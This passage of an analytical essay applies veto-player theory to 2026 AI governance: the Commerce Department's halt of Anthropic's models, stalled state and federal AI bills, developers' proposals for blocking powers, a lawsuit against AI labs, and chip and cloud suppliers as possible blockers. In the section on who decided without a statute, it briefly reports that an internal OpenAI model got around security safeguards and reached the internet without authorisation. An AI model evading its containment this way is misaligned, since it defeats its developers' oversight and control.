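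CNBC's sources were anonymous and the White House issued an official denial, so the extent of the government's control remains uncertain. Other evidence makes some control likely. The executive order invites developers to select trusted partners together with the government, Altman described approval customer by customer, and Lutnick attached a list of permitted users to the June letter on Mythos 5. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also quotes Lutnick's public statement that Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", which is hard to reconcile with the government approving nothing.

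A bank or software company on the list that gets a strong hacking model a month early can repair its systems before attackers have anything similar, while one left off has to wait. Whoever picks the names can protect the most important systems first, and can also use the list to reward friends.

The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. The White House finalised it in August but had not published the text by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). The text was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site *Lawfare*, which models the framework covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether early release now requires the government's agreement or whether the government still only requests that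 developers seek it, a request they find hard to refuse.

### Where the power went

The test used earlier for veto players gives a different answer for each episode.

| Episode | Was agreement necessary in law? | Was it necessary in practice? | How long did the limit last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | For foreign nationals, if the order was valid | For everyone, because Anthropic could not check nationality | 18 days, or 14 for approved users of Mythos 5 |
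| GPT-5.6 | No | Probably, given the order against Anthropic | About 13 days |
| Choice of early users | Not under the executive order | Reportedly yes, but the White House denies it | No end date reported |

Each of these limits took power from a developer. Anthropic and OpenAI had decided for themselves when to release a model and to whom, but for some weeks they could not. By the simplest count, a release now had two veto players instead of one. Madison might have welcomed this kind of restraint on an operator.

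One department could halt the models and then release them on terms it negotiated itself, without anyone else's agreement. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications, but Kessler told the House committee that an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval, and that the one sent to Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review.

This speed fits the theory closely. Anthropic had acted first by releasing the models. If stopping it had required several bodies to agree, any one of them could have protected it by refusing. Only Commerce had to act, so the models were off within hours. Lutnick had also acted first, but overruling the order would have taken much longer. Congress would have had to pass a new law, which Trump could veto, and a court could have ruled only after someone sued. His position was much like that of the presidents Moe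 and Howell describe, who issue an order and leave its opponents to assemble a majority.

Power therefore moved from the companies to the executive more than it spread among several actors. The executive also wants these models for its own use. The Congressional Research Service notes that on 5 June Trump directed national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. A government that can keep a model from others while obtaining it for its own agencies does more than neutrally restrain AI companies.

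Congress kept one source of leverage, its control over funding. At the July hearing, Kessler defended a budget that would raise the bureau's enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. The executive order also relies on existing funds, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse. If the programme grows, the administration may need Congress to vote for funding, which it did not need in June.

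### The case for fast action and the objections to it

The security case for halting a model is that stopping a safe one for eighteen days does only temporary harm to customers, while leaving a dangerous one running can do harm that nobody can undo. An attacker can use it against a hospital or power company before officials have met to discuss it. Anthropic had made Fable 5 widely available and had itself described the underlying model as better at hacking than any other. A short delay can also have a lasting benefit if defenders use the time to repair their systems, which the official quoted by Axios said was the government's intention.

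Anthropic's own warnings strengthened the government's position. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon will eventually find a government that believes it. Anthropic also accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to do so under a statute, with a clear and fair process.

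Acting quickly also has drawbacks for security. The organisations that lost access to Mythos 5 were using it to defend computer systems, and Axios reports that its withdrawal weakened the cyber capabilities of allied countries. The need for haste may justify letting one official stop a model on a Friday evening, but it does not justify Commerce's open-ended licence requirement or keeping the reasons from the public after the danger has passed.

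Most of the legal criticism concerns that second stage. The Just Security analysis calls on Commerce to publish what the threat is, what steps would remove it, and how likely similar restrictions on other models are. Without such guidance, other developers cannot tell from the case how to avoid the same treatment. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, criticises the executive order itself for relying on broad discretion and seeking to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability to the courts. Heath wrote on 8 June, four days before the letter to Anthropic.

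Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. That concern applies even if every official has acted in good faith so far, because a company that depends on informal approval has a reason not to annoy the people who give it. It might avoid criticising the government in public, or drop terms of use that officials dislike.

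Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and Kahn reports that some people saw the export order as further punishment. The later request to OpenAI weakens this explanation. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took that request as a sign that the policy would apply to the whole industry. OpenAI was treated more gently, but according to the official, the administration had also started with a request to Anthropic and turned to compulsion only when that failed. The available evidence does not establish the administration's motive.

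Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that the executive order contains the basis of a workable system but fails because it is not mandatory. This can be reconciled with Cato's objection that the government has too much power, because a public and binding rule would give the government a firmer veto over dangerous releases and also limit the reasons for which it could use that veto. The practice since June has had neither advantage, because a developer may find the review hard to refuse and cannot read the rules.

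### How far the cases reach

These episodes involve one government and two developers over a single summer, and both developers gave way quickly. They show that a government can stop a frontier model within hours when the developer keeps the weights closed, runs the service itself and has a great deal to lose under that government's laws. These cases are not enough to predict how often governments will do so, or whether a developer that went to court would win. They also exclude any requests that never became public and any plans that a developer quietly changed to avoid a confrontation.

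The same methods would work much less well on a model whose weights anyone can download, because no single company could switch it off. On 17 July, just over two weeks after Fable 5 returned, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which CNBC described as having largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. Sacks called the news concerning and warned that the rest of the world would not follow American rules. Commerce's agreement may have been necessary for the use of two models, but similar abilities could reach the market from elsewhere without it.

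## Deadlock over AI law and who decided in the meantime

The US Commerce Department used an export law to halt Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026 because Congress had passed no statute on the release of frontier models. Congress still had not passed one by early December. This deadlock is a rough test of veto-player theory. The theory's simplest prediction is that nothing changes while lawmakers disagree. Its argument about courts and civil servants suggests instead that whoever can act without lawmakers gains power, which in AI could be a model's operator or the executive branch. The test is only observational, since nobody can see what a united Congress would have done in the same period.

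### California's two attempts

California's legislature made the first serious attempt at a binding rule in 2024, when it passed SB 1047. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required developers to write a safety plan and to be able to shut a model down completely, and it prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

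Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, after both chambers had passed it. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, not how people used them, and that this might give the public a false sense of security. Two-thirds of each chamber could have overridden the veto, but the legislature had not overridden any governor for more than forty years.

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill from the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It makes large developers publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns, but it gives officials no power to stop a release. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law, and Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes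 all three as transparency laws.

This sequence fits the formal model well. The legislature proposed a large change and the governor refused, so the legislature proposed one closer to the status quo, which he accepted. But Governor Newsom's position may have moved too. Between the two bills, a group of experts he had commissioned recommended transparency rules, and the outcome would look the same if their report had changed his mind.

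### Congress and the state laws

Much of the argument in Washington has been about pre-emption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then tried to put pre-emption into the annual defence bill, but congressional leaders left it out after objections from both parties.

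President Trump responded in December 2025 with an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Republican and Democratic states both kept legislating, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026).

The states had acted first, and overruling them required the House, the Senate and usually the president to agree, so deadlock in Congress protected their laws. Each failed attempt at pre-emption left those laws in force, much as disagreement among European governments once protected the rulings of the Court of Justice. AI law therefore changed at the state level, which a count of federal statutes would miss.

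In 2026, members of Congress began to offer pre-emption and safety rules together. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. The draft also required audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

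House Democrats were in the minority and could not have blocked the bill there. Their rejection mattered mainly as a sign of what Senate Democrats, who had enough seats to sustain a filibuster, might do.

By September three senators were negotiating another package: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays Reuters' account of the terms. Developers would have a duty to design their most capable models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

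The senators had published no text and had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts. Cruz had already cancelled one markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

A package covering both issues could end the deadlock, as in the formal model. Supporters of pre-emption would have to accept a federal power to block AI models, and supporters of that power would have to accept the loss of state laws.

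| Attempt | Main effect | Whose agreement was missing |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Prohibit the release of models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | The governor |
| Federal budget bill, 2025 | Stop states enforcing AI laws for ten years | The Senate |
| Federal defence bill, late 2025 | Override state AI laws | Congressional leaders, facing objections from both parties |
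| House draft, June 2026 | Require audits and freeze some state laws for three years | House Democrats, and probably enough Democratic senators to end a filibuster |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Let the government block releases and override state laws | The negotiators, who had not agreed on the government's powers |

The failures of 2024 and 2025 support the theory more strongly than the two in 2026, because in the earlier cases an identifiable player refused a finished proposal, while in 2026 no chamber voted on either package. A committee chair can kill a bill by never scheduling it, which makes the chair one of the irregular veto players that Tsebelis expected case studies to find. But a chair who doesn't schedule a bill may also be waiting for others to agree, or may have other priorities. Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*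 that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers by September, so Congress did not lack proposals.

The positions will change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation, but it will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Under the model, pre-emption without strong safety rules should become harder to pass, while strong rules that the president dislikes will remain difficult to pass.

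### Who decided without a federal statute

Developers made many of the most important decisions themselves. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without authorisation. Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model until at least January. It also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between finishing a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make later models more capable.

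These restraints have commercial costs, which both companies acknowledge, but each company decides when its own restraint ends. The leading developers signed an accord at the White House on 29 September, but it was voluntary and so did not change this. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, point out that no new laws or real enforcement had followed by 2 December.

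The states decided what large developers had to disclose. The executive decided for eighteen days who could use two of Anthropic's models, and it influenced who received OpenAI's next model. Courts played little part in these decisions.

The prediction that nothing changes is therefore right only about federal statutes. The prediction that the operator gains fits training and internal use best, because no federal statute requires a developer to get approval for either. The prediction that the executive gains fits public release best, because officials had an export law they could stretch. The last two can both be right because they concern different stages of a model's life. A developer that keeps a model to itself avoids the government's checks on release and can still use the model to build the next one.

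Developers were already free to train what they liked before Congress started arguing, so "gains" may be a misleading word for them. Deadlock preserved that freedom while the models became far more capable, so it came to cover much more consequential decisions. This is drift in Hacker's sense. The evidence that deadlock caused the executive's gain is weaker. Commerce might have used its export powers in June even if Congress had passed a safety law, although a law with its own procedure would have made a private letter harder to justify.

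### Proposals for a legal power to block models

The two leading American developers published plans for a federal law in June 2026 but disagreed about whether the government should have a veto. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that CAISI, the government's AI testing office, evaluate the most capable models before their public release. The evaluation would be compulsory, but CAISI would only recommend changes, and the developer would decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a deadline set in the law, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

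Under this plan, CAISI could delay a release only until the deadline, so it would not be a veto player. It would still have some influence, because the developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response. OpenAI also wanted federal agencies to stop using unevaluated frontier models on government systems, so a developer that avoided evaluation would lose a large customer.

Anthropic's plan went further. Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should be able to block or reverse a release if independent tests found unacceptable risks. This power would cover four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Constantin (2026) adds in *Anthropic wants governments to have the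 power to block dangerous AI deployments* that the company proposed fines tied to a developer's global revenue. The article appeared on 10 June, two days before Commerce showed it could stop Anthropic's models without such a law.

In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published a third plan. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman all supported independent testing and an American-led body but disagreed about Washington's role.

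On 30 November the companies spoke out again within hours of one another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would place outside evaluators inside each company and limit the use of AI to build better AI. VandeHei and Allen report that he suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to build the next one. The government could also block a training run, which Parekh considers close to a licence to train. An agency could refuse a run when a model passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards, under a defined procedure meant to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions.

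This would close the gap between training and release described above, because a developer could no longer escape the veto by keeping a model inside the company.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, should become relative to people. Developers would raise the limits only after proving that their safeguards work. Parekh points out that the essay does not specify a role for government or a means of enforcement. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman said there was no way forward without regulation.

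The companies also differ on pre-emption. OpenAI wanted a single federal framework to replace state laws on the same frontier risks. Amodei wrote in November that a federal law should mainly be a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas. With a federal floor, states could still pass stricter rules when Congress could not agree to update its own.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Sacks argued that the plan would impose fixed costs that large companies could absorb, and that it would not work for the many small custom models that businesses build. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he had already said he wanted AI developers to be disciplined by product liability, under which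 companies pay for harm their products cause, rather than by an approval system. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him as saying that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

The fixed costs of audits and resident evaluators do take up a larger share of a small company's budget, and a firm that already works with the testing agency would probably get approval faster than a newcomer. However, Amodei's June plan applied only above a threshold of computing power, and OpenAI wanted to cover only the most capable models. Whether small firms stayed exempt would depend on how the threshold changed as training became cheaper. Liability raises the cost of causing harm, but it doesn't let anyone stop a release beforehand.

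Not everyone who distrusts the companies reaches Sacks's conclusion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks that regulation shapes markets for the better and that a race between unregulated companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A rule that slows every developer could protect the leader, but that is a stronger reason to be careful about who writes the rule and sets the thresholds than to have no rule.

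### A lawsuit to stop development

A court could block an AI company even if Congress passes no law. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, a consumer-rights group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal reported that month that the plaintiffs were asking for a halt to further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

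If the plaintiffs won an order, the developers would need to satisfy a judge before continuing, even though no legislature had voted for such a rule. The court would have a veto over development, at least until a higher court reversed it. The deadlock also helps this strategy, because the players who would have to pass a law overturning the ruling have been unable to agree on AI.

The plaintiffs still face serious obstacles. They are asking a court to apply a general business law to a risk that lies mostly in the future, and to stop a whole field of development when courts normally deal with particular practices. A court hesitant to do that could order something narrower. Developers outside the case, including those abroad, could continue. Federal pre-emption might also remove the legal basis for the suit, depending on its wording, so both sides have a further stake in the debate in Congress.

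### Why governments do not agree with one another

International agreement is harder because no majority can bind a state that refuses. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British institute Chatham House, argues that binding coordination on many aspects of AI is currently close to impossible. The United States has no incentive to restrict its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. Middle powers such as Britain want investment and growth, and many poorer countries prioritize access to the technology.

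Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress only after a crisis, when doing nothing becomes too damaging. Their examples are the nuclear safety rules that followed the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 and the banking rules that followed the financial crisis of 2007–08. They write that crises "weaken vetoes", much as the expiring permit did in the formal model. A crisis does not guarantee a good agreement, though, and they cite the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. They therefore recommend drafting treaties and building technical institutions before a crisis occurs.

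One objection is that this account understates narrow agreements, although the paper accepts that limited coordination is possible in narrow domains and recommends diplomatic back-channels. In September 2026, six months after the paper appeared, the White House took steps to set up a similar channel, a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Amodei welcomed these steps. A hotline does not require either country to give up a model or admit an inspector, so the two could agree on one while remaining far apart on everything else. The hotline qualifies the paper's pessimism but does not contradict its claim about binding limits on frontier AI.

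A smaller group of states could agree more easily. Amodei's June essay proposed a coalition of democracies that would coordinate regulation and share chips among its members. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) objects that the coalition could not verify what happens outside its borders and would lack legitimacy among the states it excludes. He points out that nuclear inspection covers rivals as well as friends. He also gives a counterexample, the attempt to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, which collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft after a decade of work. States excluded because they would refuse an agreement would still be free to build what the members have agreed not to.

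### Other explanations for the deadlock

Lobbying, as well as veto players, could explain the lack of a federal law. But by late 2026 the largest developers were publicly asking for regulation and still not getting it. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. This counts against the simple view that the leading companies were blocking all rules.

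It does not rule out lobbying as an explanation, because companies can support regulation in general while opposing any particular bill. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and its own plan two years later did not include the power to block a model. Greg Brockman, who signed the November essay with Altman, was also an early backer of Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million and opposed strict state AI laws. Lobbying can also work through veto players, since an interest group can stop a federal bill by winning over just one of them.

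Competition with China explains the international deadlock better than the domestic one. Wilkinson and colleagues report that people often cite the race when opposing calls for a slowdown. Yet the Senate did not suspend state laws in 2025 despite the same fear, and Amodei supports binding regulation but also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Fear of China can lead a politician to support either weak rules or strict rules at home combined with tighter controls on chip exports.

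Uncertainty about the risks was probably a good reason for caution about legislating in the early years. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real problem. He has an interest in this account because it defends Anthropic's earlier preference for transparency rules. It fits the shift in proposals from disclosure towards a power to block as models became better at hacking. But it explains the lack of a statute less well, because the clearer evidence of 2026 led to stronger drafts in Congress but no vote on any of them.

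## Chip makers and cloud companies as blockers

A chip maker or cloud company can refuse to serve a developer without waiting for a new law, so one could in principle have halted a frontier model while Congress and foreign governments were failing to agree on AI. Whether such a company has a veto depends mainly on whether the developer could switch to another supplier.

### What each supplier can withhold

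The Dutch company ASML sells its scanners to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips that other firms design. Nvidia, in California, designs AI chips, has TSMC make them and sells them to cloud companies, which install them in data centres and rent them out.

ASML has no competitor for its most advanced machines, and TSMC has only small ones in contract chip-making. TSMC's share of that market reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) puts the nearest two, South Korea's Samsung and China's SMIC, at 5.9% and 5.4%. These figures cover all chips and probably understate how dependent AI companies are on TSMC. Its share is nearly 90% for the most advanced manufacturing processes, according to International Business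 Times.

Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, and most of the rest comes from chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. TSMC makes the chips for all three companies, so a developer that switches from Nvidia to Google still depends on TSMC.

The cloud market is less concentrated. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16% for the third quarter of 2026. These shares cover every kind of cloud service, but ownership of AI chips is more concentrated. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

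The suppliers also differ in how soon a refusal would hurt. The times in this table are rough inferences from how the chain works.

| Supplier | What it can withhold | When the operator would notice |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | New machines, spare parts and maintenance | After years, as chip factories fall behind |
| TSMC | Future chips | After months, as stocks run out |
| Nvidia | Future chips, software updates and technical support | After months for chips, gradually for support |
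| Cloud company | The running service | At once, if the operator rents its chips |

Once a chip is delivered, the buyer can usually use it without the maker's consent, but the makers of some machines further up the supply chain can still block their use. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its most advanced scanners in Taiwan if China invaded.

Nvidia has argued against having the power to disable its own chips remotely. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published an essay titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* A bill then before Congress would have required exported chips to include a way to check their location, and some people in Washington also wanted a way to disable them remotely. Chinese regulators had just summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its chips. Reber argued that a built-in switch would help hackers and damage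 trust in American technology.

The security objection is serious because anyone who stole the means of switching off chips could shut down many data centres at once. It is strongest against a switch that one party controls, and some designs would require several parties to approve a shutdown. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, because a customer with a choice would presumably avoid a chip that its maker could turn off. A company that can disable chips abroad can also expect its government to ask it to do so. For these reasons, a veto over the use of its chips might be mostly a liability for Nvidia.

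### The arithmetic of substitutes

Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier has a 0.2 chance of refusing a particular developer and decides independently of the others. If the developer needs all five of its suppliers, any one of them can block it, and the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. If three suppliers can each do the same job, the developer is blocked only when all three refuse, and the chance of that is 0.2³, or 0.008.

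Real supply chains combine the two arrangements. With five stages and three interchangeable suppliers at each, the chance that at least one stage is blocked is 1 − 0.992⁵, or about 0.04. If one of the five stages has only a single supplier, the chance rises to about 0.23, and nearly all of that risk comes from that supplier. An extra cloud company therefore barely lowers a developer's risk of being blocked when every chip the developer could use comes from the same factory.

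The calculation also assumes that suppliers decide independently. If several of them answer to one government, a single order can make them all refuse. For example, if half of each supplier's refusals come from a government order that every supplier obeys, the chance of an order is 0.1. When there is no order, each supplier refuses for its own reasons with a chance of about 0.11, which keeps its overall chance of refusing at 0.2.

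| Arrangement | All refusals independent | Half from a shared order | All from a shared order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five essential suppliers: at least one refuses | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Three interchangeable suppliers: all refuse | 0.008 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The chance that all three interchangeable suppliers refuse together has risen about twelvefold, even though no individual supplier has become more likely to refuse. For the five essential suppliers, the chance of a block has fallen because their refusals now tend to coincide. In the last column, the number of suppliers makes no difference. This is the probabilistic counterpart of absorption, because five companies that always take the government's position amount to one veto player.

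### How far developers have spread their risk

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. SpaceX, which builds its own AI models, also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

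This spread of suppliers protects developers against a refusal, though they may mainly have wanted more chips than any one company could supply. That need for capacity also limits the protection, because the three-supplier calculation assumes that any one supplier could take over the whole job, and at this scale it often could not. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would do the same work. It estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million.

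Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI's share was 10–15% of all the AI compute then operating. If a company supplying half of OpenAI's compute withdrew, OpenAI would have to replace some 870,000 H100-equivalents, or 5–7.5% of the world's supply. The five leading American developers together probably used less than half of the world's supply, so the chips exist, but other customers are presumably using most of them. A sudden refusal by a large cloud company could therefore set back a developer's research and leave it unable to serve many of its customers. It would be much less likely to take a finished model out of use, because running one copy requires few chips.

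Long contracts make a sudden refusal less likely. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI mostly rents chips on long-term contracts, and a cloud company that broke one would risk a lawsuit and lost revenue. Refusing to renew a contract when it ends is much easier.

Developers are also acquiring their own hardware. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both interested in doing so, and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. By the third quarter, Anthropic was selling enough computing services to hold 2% of the cloud market, according to Haranas's figures. Google already owns its hardware, as the others seem to want to. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly in chips it designed itself. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, therefore rents mainly from its parent company.

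Anthropic would be less vulnerable to a cloud company's refusal to serve it if it owned Google's chips, but it would still depend on Google, a direct competitor, to sell it more chips and on TSMC to make them.

### Two disputed customers of Microsoft

Microsoft provides the clearest case of a cloud company cutting off a customer on its own initiative. In August 2025 *The Guardian* and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, though Microsoft kept its other business with the military.

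Microsoft took about seven weeks to investigate and decide, which gave the unit time to prepare. *The Guardian* reported that the unit moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the August story and, according to the paper's intelligence sources, planned to transfer it to Amazon. Losing the AI services may still have disrupted the unit's work, but the refusal probably did not stop the surveillance. If the sources were right, Amazon, a direct competitor, was ready to take the business.

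The other case began in February 2025, when President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Smith replied in June that Microsoft had never stopped or suspended its services to the court.

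Both versions can be true, since the court could have kept its contract while one official lost an account. The dispute is over who disconnected Khan and whether Microsoft insisted on it. The German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported in October that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

When a supplier refuses service, the customer needs a substitute beyond the control of whoever caused the refusal. Khan moved to a European supplier, and the court prepared to do the same, which makes sense if they feared that any American company would have to obey the same sanctions. Unit 8200's problem was with Microsoft, not the US government, so another American company would do.

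Neither case involved training a frontier model. A training run that needs tens of thousands of linked chips is much harder to move than email or stored recordings, so a cloud company's refusal to host one would probably block the customer for longer. Microsoft's record does show that cloud companies sometimes turn away a large customer even when no public order requires it.

### Chip exports and the need for three agreements

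The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that met the limits, and from 2025 the government alternately tightened and loosened the controls.

| Date | American decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | A worldwide licensing system for AI chips, the AI Diffusion Rule | The new administration announced in May that it would not enforce it |
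| April 2025 | A halt to exports of the H20, a chip designed to meet the earlier limits | The administration allowed exports again three months later |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of applications to sell the more powerful H200 | Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing restricted imports |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | Nvidia announced the same week that it had stopped shipping H200s to China |

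Brooke Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes the H20 reversal, and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, covers the history of the licensing system. No statute changed in either case. The executive both imposed and withdrew the controls, so a chip maker could gain or lose the power to sell abroad within a few months.

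Selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China required the agreement of several veto players. Washington had to license the sale, Nvidia had to be willing to sell, and Beijing had to approve the import. Washington gave way first. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, the change followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. The American government also arranged to collect a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States.

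Beijing then held the chips back because it wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, but by early November some 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China. An H200 has roughly the raw speed of an H100, so the stock amounted to more than half of the computing power that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, was likely to produce in 2026. The buyers and the seller both wanted the sale, but their governments' vetoes decided the outcome.

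On 17 November Colette Kress, who had taken over as interim chief executive after Huang resigned, said Nvidia was no longer shipping the chips to China, but gave no reason. The company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there in the previous quarter, so stopping was costly. Nvidia may have been responding to Beijing's restrictions or to the new American rule, or it may have decided that the trade was no longer worth the political trouble. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, on "national security dynamics" that were changing the company's market. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls the same day, which suggests that the company was making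 its own decisions, but with its government in mind.

The US government did not act as a single player either. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes divisions within the administration over chip sales abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, issued the November rule, but according to a BIS statement (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it. Kessler, who runs the bureau, had earlier pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Control of one veto seems to have moved between officials who wanted different things, rather than several agencies each having a veto.

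### A delivered chip and the state that licensed it

The November rule restricts a option that earlier controls had left open, which was for Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips to rent them in data centres in other countries. Morrison Foerster explains that companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to firms headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed. That is roughly 760 H100s, while a frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips.

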